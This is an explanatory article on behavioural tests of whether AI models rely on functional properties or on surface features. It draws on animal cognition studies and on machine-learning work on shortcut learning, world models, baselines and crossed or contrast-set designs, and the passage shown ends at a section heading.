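# Behavioural tests of whether AI models represent functional properties or surface features

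## What the tests ask, and the animal experiments behind them

In behavioural tests of what an AI model represents, researchers change one feature of an input and measure how the model's response changes. They do this because a correct answer alone doesn't show what in the input produced it. A model that picks the harmful request out of a list may have worked out what each request would lead to, or it may have reacted to an alarming word. A model that correctly predicts a program's output may have followed the program's steps or read a helpfully named variable. In ordinary examples, alarming words and harmful requests usually appear together, and programmers usually name variables after what they hold, so either method earns much the same score.

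The *functional property* in a task is the property that determines the correct response, such as what the program outputs or whether a tool can do the job. A *surface feature* is one that can change without changing the correct response, such as wording, layout or the name of a variable. A *confound* is a second feature that varies together with the one under test, so that either could explain the result. Varying the two features independently shows which one the response follows.

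The quantity to measure is the *differential response*, the difference between a system's responses to two inputs that differ in one chosen feature. If r(x) is the response to an input x, such as the probability that a model answers "yes", and x′ is a copy of x with one feature edited, the differential response is r(x′) − r(x). A system that tracks the functional property should change its response when that property changes (*sensitivity*) and keep its response when only surface features change (*invariance*). A model can easily achieve invariance alone by answering "yes" to everything, or sensitivity alone by changing its answer after every edit.

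This way of testing has a long history in the study of animals, which cannot report what they noticed.

### Clever Hans

Around 1904, a horse in Berlin named Hans appeared to add, read, spell and keep track of the date. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked a question, and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. A commission investigated in September 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then took over the inquiry. *Clever Hans*, his account first published in 1907, describes how he varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner.

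Hans was right far more often when the questioner knew the answer, and when he could see the questioner. When experimenters showed him number cards that no person present could see, 8% of his 49 answers were right, compared with 98% of 42 when the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans knew both. Hans got 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated each sum knowing the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so a tired or unsettled horse could not account for the failures. When large blinders kept Hans from seeing the questioner, he gave 2 right answers out of 35, compared with 89% of 56 when he could see the questioner.

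Earlier trials with blinders that were too small had given much less clear results. Hans kept straining to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He was right in 72% of those doubtful trials, but in only 24% of the 25 trials where the questioner was certainly out of view. Von Osten had counted the doubtful trials as unseen. Combining the two groups gives Hans a score of a little over half without seeing the questioner, which hides the effect of the visual cue.

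Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads up slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping when they leaned and stopped when they jerked their heads. Pfungst then tested Hans with cues that contradicted the question. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but didn't move until 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. They are better evidence than the trials with blinders, because a horse in blinders might fail for many reasons (Hans tore at the lines when tied), while very few explanations predict exactly 20 taps.

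Even these precautions failed once. Hans answered 4 of 14 calendar questions correctly when nobody present was supposed to know the answers, but the horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to know the dates. When the questions were about more remote dates, Hans stopped answering correctly.

### Hooks, curves and bark

New Caledonian crows passed the kind of test that Hans failed. They make hooked sticks and use them to pull prey out of holes, which works only if the bird inserts the hooked end. *New Caledonian crows attend to multiple functional properties of complex tools* (St Clair and Rutz, 2013) reports tests on crows caught at a site where the hooked end of a natural tool is also the end where the shaft curves most and where the crow has stripped off the bark. A crow that always gets its tool the right way round could therefore be going by the hook, the curve or the pale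 stripped wood.

The experiment used eight wild-caught crows. Each bird found one tool at a time on top of a log, with a piece of meat about a metre away in a hole seven centimetres deep, and the experimenters recorded which end it put in first. The first three tools were replicas of natural ones, with all three features at the same end. They lay flat, or stood with the hook up or down. One bird broke the hooks off two of its tools and was left out of those comparisons. In all the other trials with these tools, the crows inserted the hooked end first. This showed that the birds could do the task with tools they had not made, and that they were not just using each tool the way they found it.

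The next four tools do not occur in nature. Each lacked one of the three features and had the other two at opposite ends, so the bird had to choose between those two. Two of the four had the hook and the curve at opposite ends, with the hook placed differently in each.

| Tool | End inserted first | Crows | Two-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook against stripped bark, no curve | Hook | 8 of 8 | 0.008 |
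| Curve against stripped bark, no hook | Curve | 8 of 8 | 0.008 |
| Hook against curve, no stripped bark (first version) | Hook | 6 of 7 | 0.125 |
| Hook against curve, no stripped bark (second version) | Hook | 7 of 8 | 0.070 |

The p-values are calculated by assuming that each crow picked an end at random. The chance of all eight agreeing would then be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. With one dissenter, the chance of a split at least that uneven rises to 18/256, or 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. An experiment with eight animals and one choice each can therefore reach that threshold only if all eight agree. Combining the two hook-against-curve results to get 13 of 15 would not help much, since it counts the same birds twice. The one crow that chose the curve did so on both tools, which suggests a habit rather than a slip, but eight birds are too few to tell whether a minority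 of crows choose by the curve.

Several controls guard against other explanations. Each crow had its own set of tools, cut from stems that were matched for length and thickness and then randomly assigned to the different designs. If all eight birds had used the same sticks, a quirk of one stick could have looked like a preference for hooks. The experimenters laid the tools down pointing in random directions, so that a habit of grabbing the nearer end would not favour any feature, and they randomised the order within each part of the experiment. The natural-looking tools always came first, so the birds had just practised with hooks at the working end. But the curve and the stripped bark were also at that end, so the practice should not have favoured the hook over either of them.

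The results support only the conclusion that the hook itself affects these birds' choices, beyond the features that normally come with it. The role of the bark is less clear because it lost both of its comparisons. Showing that it affects the final choice at all would require another tool, with bark stripped at one end and nothing at the other. St Clair and Rutz insist that the preference is not evidence that crows understand how hooks work. It could be inherited, learned, or most likely both. They compare the crows to hermit crabs, which choose good shells but aren't thought to understand what makes a shell good.

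It is also unclear which features count as "surface" features. St Clair and Rutz suggest that the curve may help a crow place the tip where both eyes can see it, and that stripped wood may slide more easily or be easier to see in a dark hole. If so, a crow that relies on the curve when there is no hook is choosing sensibly, and a test of hook against curve compares two useful features.

The results also depended on when the crows' behaviour was scored. When they first picked up tools in which the hook conflicted with another cue, half of them or fewer held the hooked end in the working position (2 of 7, 4 of 8 and 3 of 8). Most of the others turned the tool round before using it, so scoring only the first grab would have made the birds look indifferent to hooks. St Clair and Rutz tentatively suggest, given the small number of birds, that crows use the conspicuous curve and bark to guide the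 first grab, then use the small hook to correct it. The finding doesn't extend to every tool, because in an earlier experiment crows of the same species paid little attention to the barbs on tools cut from pandanus leaves and often used them with the barbs facing the wrong way.

### Monkeys, rodents and parrots

In *Artifactual Kinds and Functional Design-Features*, an earlier primate study, Hauser (1997) gave cotton-top tamarins (small South American monkeys) a cane for pulling in food, then offered them pairs of altered canes. The tamarins preferred canes with a new colour or texture to canes with a new size or shape. Hauser took this to mean that they distinguish the properties that matter to a tool's function from those that do not.

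Cummins-Sebree and Fragaszy (2005), in *Choosing and Using Tools*, point out a gap in the design. The food lay inside the crook of both canes, so either cane should have worked. A monkey that simply liked canes shaped like the familiar one would have shown the same preferences. When the two researchers repeated the procedure with six capuchins, the first choices split 12 to 12 between changed texture and changed shape. The split between changed colour and changed size was 17 to 7, which was not statistically significant and was due to three of the animals. Size did make a practical difference, though, as the capuchins got the food in 22 of 23 trials with a recoloured cane and in 8 of 13 with a resized one.

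Hauser's record is another reason for caution. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had committed research misconduct, including fabricating data in a 2002 paper on the same species. He neither admitted nor denied misconduct. Harvard Magazine's *Research misconduct by former Harvard professor Marc Hauser reported* (2012) lists no findings about the 1997 paper.

Wild capuchins provide much firmer evidence. These monkeys crack palm nuts with stones. The stones have to be heavy, and among natural stones the heavy ones are also the big ones. Visalberghi, Addessi and colleagues (2009), in *Selection of Effective Stone Tools by Wild Bearded Capuchin Monkeys*, separated size from weight by offering the monkeys a small heavy artificial stone and a large light one. Across 77 trials, all eight monkeys always used the heavy stone. A monkey that touched the light stone first never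 carried it off, and always went on to try the other. In about a quarter of the trials the monkeys tapped the stones with their fingernails, apparently to judge the weight. *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?* reached a similar result with hammers that looked identical and differed only in weight. In earlier observations of wild chimpanzees, size and material had varied along with weight, so nobody could tell which property the animals were choosing by.

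Some confounds are introduced by the test itself. In *Tool-Use Training in a Species of Rodent*, Okanoya, Tokimoto and colleagues (2008) trained degus, a South American rodent, to pull in food with a small rake. Four of them then chose between the familiar rake and one that could not work. They picked the familiar rake in 72.5% of trials when the other had no blade, and in 67.5% when the other had its blade raised off the floor. But the useless rakes were also new to the animals, so a degu that simply avoided new objects would make the same choices. To check this, the experimenters paired the familiar rake with an odd-looking one that worked, and the preference disappeared (47.5%). The degus also retrieved food on every trial with working rakes of new colours, shapes and sizes, which makes this a rare animal study with evidence of both sensitivity and invariance. The preferences are modest,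 though, and the statistical analysis treats 40 choices by four animals as if they were independent. Okanoya and colleagues conclude that the degus understood the tool's function, but if St Clair and Rutz are right about the crows, a pattern of choices cannot establish that.

An animal can also know something about function and still choose by a surface feature. Lambert, Schiestl and colleagues (2017), in *Function and flexibility of object exploration in kea and New Caledonian crows*, let birds handle blocks that differed in weight and ropes that differed in stiffness. Neither difference was visible, but one visible marking, such as colour, reliably went with the weight or stiffness, while another varied freely. In the test, the first touch counted as the choice, so the birds had to decide by sight. They averaged 73% correct on the sets chosen for comparison and 50% on objects they had never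 handled, which shows that ten rewarded trials were not generally enough to learn the colour rule during the test. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the sets on which the most birds had already done well. A bird that succeeds has learned which colour goes with a heavy block, and would presumably pick the wrong block if someone swapped the colours.

### Shortcut learning in AI models

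Machine learning researchers call learning to rely on such a cue *shortcut learning*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder testing conditions. One of their examples is an image classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, it could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone, having learned little about pneumonia.

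Here the disease is the functional property and the token is a surface feature. The token is a confound because pneumonia rates differ between the hospitals. A tester could digitally replace the token on a scan with one from another hospital and leave the lungs unchanged. A classifier that relies on signs of the disease should give the edited scan almost the same score as the original. The companion test keeps the token the same and compares scans of healthy and diseased lungs.

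More test data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, as a toy example by Geirhos and colleagues shows. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess when the arrangement changed, because it had learned the positions. It could also have classified the training pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the right answers on any test set that keeps the old arrangement.

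*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) explicitly compares Clever Hans with image classifiers that rely on texture and whose accuracy collapses after changes no human viewer would notice. It treats crediting a system with too much ability and overlooking an ability it has as opposite mistakes. These classifiers are old and current models are far more capable, but a higher score still doesn't show which rule the model used.

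AI models are in some ways easier to test than crows. A crow makes a first choice with a given tool only once, whereas a researcher can give one model thousands of edited inputs, each in a fresh session. A crossed design, which tests every combination of the functional property and the surface feature, is therefore practical. A fairly literal counterpart to the crow experiment is to have AI agents choose between software tools by reading the tools' descriptions.

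Researchers can also look inside a model with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). If a probe can predict whether a scan contains pneumonia, that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it to answer. One way to find out is to change the input and observe the response. The "probe tests" that Okanoya and colleagues gave their degus were ordinary behavioural trials with unfamiliar tools and did not involve this kind of classifier.

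## Saying what the property is and what would count as tracking it

Before making any test items, researchers have to write down the functional property, the surface cues a system might use instead, and the answer each would produce on each kind of item. If they do this after seeing the results, they can fit an explanation to almost any pattern of answers.

Suppose the question is whether a short program sorts a list in ascending order, and the worry is that a model goes by the program's name. The predictions are:

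| What the program does | Its name | System that follows the program | System that follows the name | System that always answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts ascending | sort_ascending | yes | yes | yes |
| Sorts ascending | sort_descending | yes | no | yes |
| Sorts descending | sort_ascending | no | yes | yes |
| Sorts descending | sort_descending | no | no | yes |

Only the middle rows, which are rare in ordinary code, can identify the system that bases its answer on the name. Testing with the second row alone would detect that system, but the system that always answers "yes" would get a perfect score.

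### The condition and the two errors

Write F(x) for the functional property of an input x, and r(x) for the system's response. The system tracks F over a set of inputs if, for every pair x and x′ in the set:

- when F(x) = F(x′), r(x) = r(x′);
- when F(x) ≠ F(x′), r(x) ≠ r(x′).

The condition does not restrict the inputs' surface features, so the two inputs may look nearly identical or completely different. A system can violate the first line by reacting to a surface change, and the second by ignoring a functional change.

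The first line is invariance and the second is sensitivity, and neither proves much alone. Invariance means only that r(x) = g(F(x)) for some function g, which can be constant. Sensitivity rules out a constant g by requiring different outputs for different values of F.

A system that follows a surface cue S fails the first condition if the set contains inputs with the same F but different S, and fails the second if the set contains inputs with different F but the same S. If S and F agree throughout the set, as position and shape did in the pictures of stars and moons, the system meets both conditions.

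The condition also doesn't require correct answers. A system that always swapped "yes" and "no" would be wrong every time but would satisfy the condition, because it would still distinguish the two cases. The system does need at least as many possible responses as F has values. Programs can print thousands of different outputs, but a yes-or-no answer can sort them into only two groups, so researchers must either define F as coarsely as the answer or ask many questions about the same inputs. Because real responses vary by chance, "equal" in practice means equal within some tolerance.

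### Where the right answers come from

For code, the researcher can run the program to see what it outputs for a given input. Running it usually can't show that two programs agree on every input, so the property usually has to be defined over a fixed set of inputs. For moving objects, the researcher can simulate the motion from physical laws and calculate any force or speed exactly.

Researchers can also define the property themselves. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, generated pictures of shapes and defined 18 invented words for them, such as "dax" and "blick". Each word stands for one combination of layout (three options), shape (three) and edge (clean or fuzzy). Their unit test, a pass-or-fail check of the kind programmers use, requires the system to predict the word that the definition gives. In a second set of pictures, they also paired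 each word with its own colour at a chosen rate, up to 100%. At 100%, colour predicts the word in the training pictures as well as the definition does.

Human judgement can differ from a stipulated rule. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each word and asked them to label new pictures. The majority answer matched the definition only 63% of the time (guessing would give 5.6%), partly because people had trouble telling clean edges from fuzzy ones. If the majority answer had been the standard, a model that applied the definitions perfectly would have scored 63%. For other properties, such as whether a request is harmful, no rule or simulation can determine the answer, so human judgement has to be the standard, and disagreement between people limits how fine a difference the test can measure.

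Some features look superficial but carry evidence. A comment in a program doesn't change the output, so it is a surface feature if the question is what the program prints. But it matters if the question is whether the program has a bug, because a bug is a mismatch between what the code does and what the programmer meant, and the comment may be the only statement of that intent. A researcher who edited the comment and expected the same answer would mark a sensible response as an error. Even when the question is about output, a reader who can't trace the whole program is right to give the comment some weight. A test with misleading comments can measure whether a model follows the comment when the code plainly contradicts it.

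### Taxi routes and board games

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, stated the condition exactly for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a board game, the state is the position on the board. F(x) is the state that a sequence of moves x leads to, and the response is the set of continuations the model accepts. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

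Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether the model's top choice for the next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues show why this test is weak with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

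The remedy is to look further ahead. By a classic result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two distinct states differ in at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other, but that continuation may be long. This leads to two measures:

- **Compression** uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence and check whether the model also accepts them after the second. One disagreement gives the pair a score of zero.
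- **Distinction** uses sequences that lead to different states. The researchers list the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second. *Recall* is the share of these that the model accepts after the first sequence only. *Precision* starts from the continuations that the model separates in this way, and is the share that the rules separate too.

The random Connect 4 player is the counterpart of the system that always answers "yes". It accepts every continuation of every sequence, so it gets a perfect compression score and zero recall.

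The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths under simulated traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks. The state was the current intersection and the destination. The compression test compared two routes with the same number of turns, so length could not explain a difference.

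Nearly 100% of all three models' next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model really were the shortest. The new measures gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with random detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0% |
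| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 74% |

The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly but often treated the same state differently depending on how the taxi had reached it. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the model's compression score was 100%, so the inconsistency appeared only in longer continuations. They also drew the street map implied by the model's routes, and it contained impossible streets and flyovers. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, and it was much closer to the real one.

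The contrast was sharper for models trained on Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98, though both did well on the older tests. When the experimenters replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones, the championship model completed a valid game only 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games.

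They also gave language models of the time seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. (According to the paper's text, every model scored below 40%, but its results include 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.) Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model that reasons before answering can give different answers to the same prompt.

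Compression is a harsh measure because a single disagreement in 30 continuations fails the pair. If a model disagreed with itself on 2.3% of continuations, independently, about half of all pairs would fail (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5). The shortest-path models' low distinction recall is also partly to be expected from their training. The measure requires a model to accept every legal turn, but those models learned from routes that almost never turn away from the destination. The detour results are harder to dismiss because any valid route passes, however roundabout.

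Some of the random-walk model's inconsistency came from too little training. The original model made only one pass through the data, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) found that performance was still improving at that point. After six passes, a standard transformer reached 0.65 on compression and 85% on detours. Adding an objective that trains the model to predict its own next internal state raised these to 0.71 and 95%. Improving one half of the condition can worsen the other. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that bringing routes with the same future closer together slightly lowered distinction precision, although a further technique avoided the loss.

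A more serious challenge is that the compression test is confounded. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, inspected 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the original random-walk model's activations after both routes. When they kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167 and illegal moves became more common. The low scores therefore depended heavily on how difficult and unfamiliar the rest of the journey was, and not simply on a failure to treat two routes to one place as equivalent.

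This also weakens the control for the street map. Random errors are spread evenly over the routes, whereas the model's errors were especially likely late in long journeys when the destination was still far off. Training almost never included that situation. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position in the activations after every move, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, so the model's poor tracking of its position explains part of the problem but not all of it. The shortest-path model did much worse in their analysis, as they could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in it.

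### Orbits

A model can also satisfy the condition on the task it was trained for but fail it on a new one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by *fine-tuning* models, which means training them a little further on small new datasets. In the simplest version, they give every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled examples, and collect its predictions for other inputs. Two different states will share a label about half the time, so one matching prediction doesn't show that the model confuses them. They therefore repeat the test with 100 sets of labels. A model that separates the two states should not give them matching predictions every time.

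If m(x) is the fine-tuned model's prediction for x, the two scores are:

- *respecting state*: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state;
- *distinguishing state*: 1 minus the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when they lead to different states.

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. In Othello, two randomly chosen games almost never reach the same board unless they consist of the same moves in a different order, so a system could pass by checking whether the games contain the same moves. To remove this shortcut, they used only openings that were all reorderings of one another.

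A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model was more likely to give matching predictions for two different boards if the boards allowed the same next moves. This suggests that it may track the set of legal moves, which is all it needed for its original task, rather than the board state.

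Vafa and colleagues claim that the scores predict how well a model learns new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which player has more pieces. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between the scores and accuracy on three such tasks, but omit the signs. Recalculating from their published scores gives negative correlations of the same size, so models with better scores tended to do worse on the new tasks. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the evidence still doesn't support the claim.

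In the best-known part of the study, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' positions, which it did almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). In Newtonian mechanics, a solar system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

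They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for two masses at distance r. To see what rule the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a control, they gave the true state to a simple method that copies from the most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law all five times, so it could have found the law if the model's predictions had followed it.

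In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received ten force values from an orbit and had to predict the rest. Most of their predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, and the models are now well out of date.

One objection to fine-tuning is that it changes what it is meant to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment but left the trained model unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's force estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data had contained only stars of one mass, and the activations now held less information about speed and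 distance. Fine-tuning can also inflate the correlation. In a supernova simulation that the models had learned badly, it raised the correlation from about 0.2 to 0.71, apparently by teaching the model the answer.

The probe result shows that the orbit model had information about force, but not that the model used this information to predict positions. Vafa and colleagues were asking what a model relies on when it learns something new, which a probe doesn't measure.

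Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the input format. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not calculate distances. With continuous coordinates and some added noise, a probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) when the model received only the last two positions. When the model received 100 positions, the probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse (0.998) better than the force (about 0.9).

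The orbit of a single planet around a star can be described by Kepler's ellipse or explained by Newton's gravitational force, and either gives the right next position. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the models that could see more of the orbit relied on the ellipse and also predicted more accurately. A model that uses the ellipse is therefore relying on a different functional property, rather than on a surface feature of the prediction task. The difference matters only on a new task, such as calculating the force. Researchers who write down only one functional property before such a test could mistake a good alternative for a shortcut.

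### Baselines that use only the surface

Researchers may miss a rival cue, however carefully they list them. As a check, they can give the same test to a *surface-only baseline*, a simple system with access only to surface features. If the baseline does well, the test can't show that the model is using anything more than surface features.

In the orbit data, a rule that always repeats a planet's previous position has a squared error about 650 times smaller than a rule that always gives the planet's average position, because planets move little between observations. A high score for predicting the next position therefore means little until one compares it with the score of the repeating rule. The transformer's error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's.

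Grammar tests give a closer comparison. Each item in the BLiMP benchmark pairs a grammatical English sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model passes by giving the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained a small transformer on Wikipedia text and used as a baseline a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts of short word sequences and represents no sentence structure. On a filtered version of BLiMP, the 5-gram model scored 55.5% and the transformer scored 72.7%.

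The baseline shows that some of the answers can be predicted from word sequences alone, and a further experiment supports this. The researchers altered the training and test text so that each function word (such as "the" or "of") depended only on the word after it. This change made local patterns more regular but broke the link between function words and phrase structure. The 5-gram model improved slightly, to 56.1%, while the transformer fell to 67.4%.

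The 17-point difference between the two scores isn't a measure of grammatical knowledge, because the two models may succeed on different items and the transformer can also use surface cues more than four words away. Yang and colleagues therefore treat BLiMP as a proxy for grammatical knowledge and accept that it can't rule out such cues.

Balanced items make this kind of baseline easier to interpret. If every surface form appears equally often with each of the two possible correct answers, any rule based only on that form will be right half the time. If a baseline reliably scores above 50% on such a test, it is using something that the researchers failed to balance.

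## Choosing what to vary

The sorting example had four kinds of item, because a program could do either of two things and have either of two names. Many tests use only two of the four combinations, and the choice of pair determines which explanations they can rule out.

### Four invented agents

Suppose an AI agent considers a software tool and either picks it or leaves it. The tool works or fails, which the agent could discover by reading its code, and its description is polished or plain. Four imaginary models pick the tool at these rates (all the numbers are invented):

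| Tool and description | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, polished | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Works, plain | 93% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Fails, polished | 6% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Fails, plain | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Function effect** (points) | 89 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| **Surface effect** (points) | 2 | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| **Interaction** (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 |

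The *function effect* is the average rise in the pick rate when a failing tool becomes a working one and the description stays the same. For model D, the rise is 95 − 60 = 35 points with polished descriptions and 90 − 5 = 85 points with plain ones, for an average of 60. The *surface effect* is the average rise when a plain description becomes polished. For D, that is 5 points for working tools and 55 for failing ones, for an average of 30. The *interaction* is the function rise with polished descriptions minus the function rise with plain ones, or 35 − 85 = −50 points.

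Model A chooses tools by whether they work, and model B chooses mostly by how the description reads. Model C gives the two equal weight. Model D picks nearly all the working tools, but it also picks most of the broken ones when their descriptions are polished.

A test with only the first and last rows couldn't tell these models apart. The pick rate falls by 91 points for A and by 90 for each of the others. This drop always equals the function effect plus the surface effect (89 + 2, 15 + 75, 45 + 45 and 60 + 30), so a large drop could come from any mixture of the two.

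The middle two rows, where function and wording point in opposite directions, are a *cue conflict*. The difference between these rows equals the function effect minus the surface effect, which is 87, −60, 0 and 30 points for the four models. This difference separates the models well, but we can't work out the size of each effect from it. For example, an agent that picked every tool half the time, regardless of the tool's function or description, would score 0, the same as model C.

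Researchers can also change one feature and hold the other fixed. Changing only the function gives a *minimal pair*, and changing only the description gives an *invariance test*. The value of the fixed feature doesn't matter for A, B and C, but it matters a lot for D. For D, an invariance test would show a change of 5 points on working tools, which many researchers would accept as a pass, but 55 points on failing tools.

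Only a crossed design, with all four rows, measures the interaction. Some interactions are artefacts of using percentages, since a model that already picks a tool 90% of the time can rise by only 10 points, whereas odds have no ceiling. A polished description raises D's odds of picking a working tool from 9:1 to 19:1, which roughly doubles them. It raises D's odds of picking a failing tool from 1:19 to 3:2, which multiplies them by 28.5. D's interaction therefore appears on both scales.

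Crossed designs can need many trials and still miss a confound. With the same number of trials in each row, the interaction's standard error is twice that of either main effect, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many trials. Each extra two-valued feature also doubles the number of combinations, so five features give 32. The design separates only the features that the researchers thought to cross. If the polished descriptions were also longer, for example, B might be choosing by length.

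Averages can hide differences between items as well. C's two scores of 50% could come from an agent that is undecided about every conflicting tool, or from one that always goes by the code for half the tools and by the description for the rest. Repeating each item several times would show which.

### Small edits that change the answer

A minimal pair is two inputs with one small difference that changes the correct answer. A *contrast set* extends this to several edits of one original. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines it as a sample of inputs within a chosen distance of the original, each with its own correct answer. A model is *consistent* on the set only if it gets every item right.

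This strict scoring exposes a model that relies on a cue the edit didn't change. If the right answer is "yes" for one item of a pair and "no" for the other, such a model gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, but its consistency is zero, while random guessing would score 25%. Like the compression measure for taxi routes, strict scoring also penalises occasional errors.

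In a minimal pair, an edit that changes the function must also change something on the surface. The model may react to the surface change instead, and no scoring rule can fix this. For example, if most of the edits change the correct answer from "yes" to "no" by inserting the word "not", a model that only detects "not" will do well.

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) avoids this by rearranging words instead of adding them. The benchmark tests whether language models understand what nine English sentence patterns imply. For example, "Anna bought Maria a gift" implies that Maria was to receive it. Each item has a sentence with one plausible and one implausible follow-up, and the model passes if it gives the plausible one the higher probability. For most patterns, the researchers ask about both participants and also swap the participants' positions, which makes the design crossed.

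The table below applies their design to a sentence about a teacher and a student and adds the answers that three simple rules would give.

| Sentence | The one who... | Correct | Choose the first noun | Always choose "teacher" | Assume the usual roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher taught the student English | gave the lesson | teacher | teacher | teacher | teacher |
| The teacher taught the student English | received the lesson | student | teacher | teacher | student |
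| The student taught the teacher English | gave the lesson | student | student | teacher | teacher |
| The student taught the teacher English | received the lesson | teacher | student | teacher | student |

Each rule gets a different two of the four items right. Without the swapped sentences, a model could get every item right by assuming the usual roles.

The benchmark has about 43,000 items. Oba and Sugawara had people check 896 of them, and the majority chose the intended answer 96.65% of the time. Small language models scored close to chance. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, an open model from 2024, did well on some patterns and badly on others, and GPT-5 handled most of them accurately. The comparison with GPT-5 isn't quite fair, though, because a version of GPT-5 wrote the test sentences. The researchers also had to estimate GPT-5's probabilities by prompting, since the actual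 values were not available.

Oba and Sugawara also tracked OLMo 2, an open model, across published snapshots from its training. The gaps between the original and swapped sentences, and between the two questions, started small, grew and then shrank again. Oba and Sugawara interpret this as the model first guessing, then relying on simple rules, then judging better. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if accuracy is high, since a model that guesses has no gap either.

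In a further test, Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words with invented ones, so that only the sentence pattern and small words such as "to" carried the meaning. Llama's scores dropped sharply on all four patterns but stayed slightly above chance. Part of the drop may come from the strangeness of the sentences, which the researchers acknowledge could make the model look less able than it is.

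### Edits with a predicted effect

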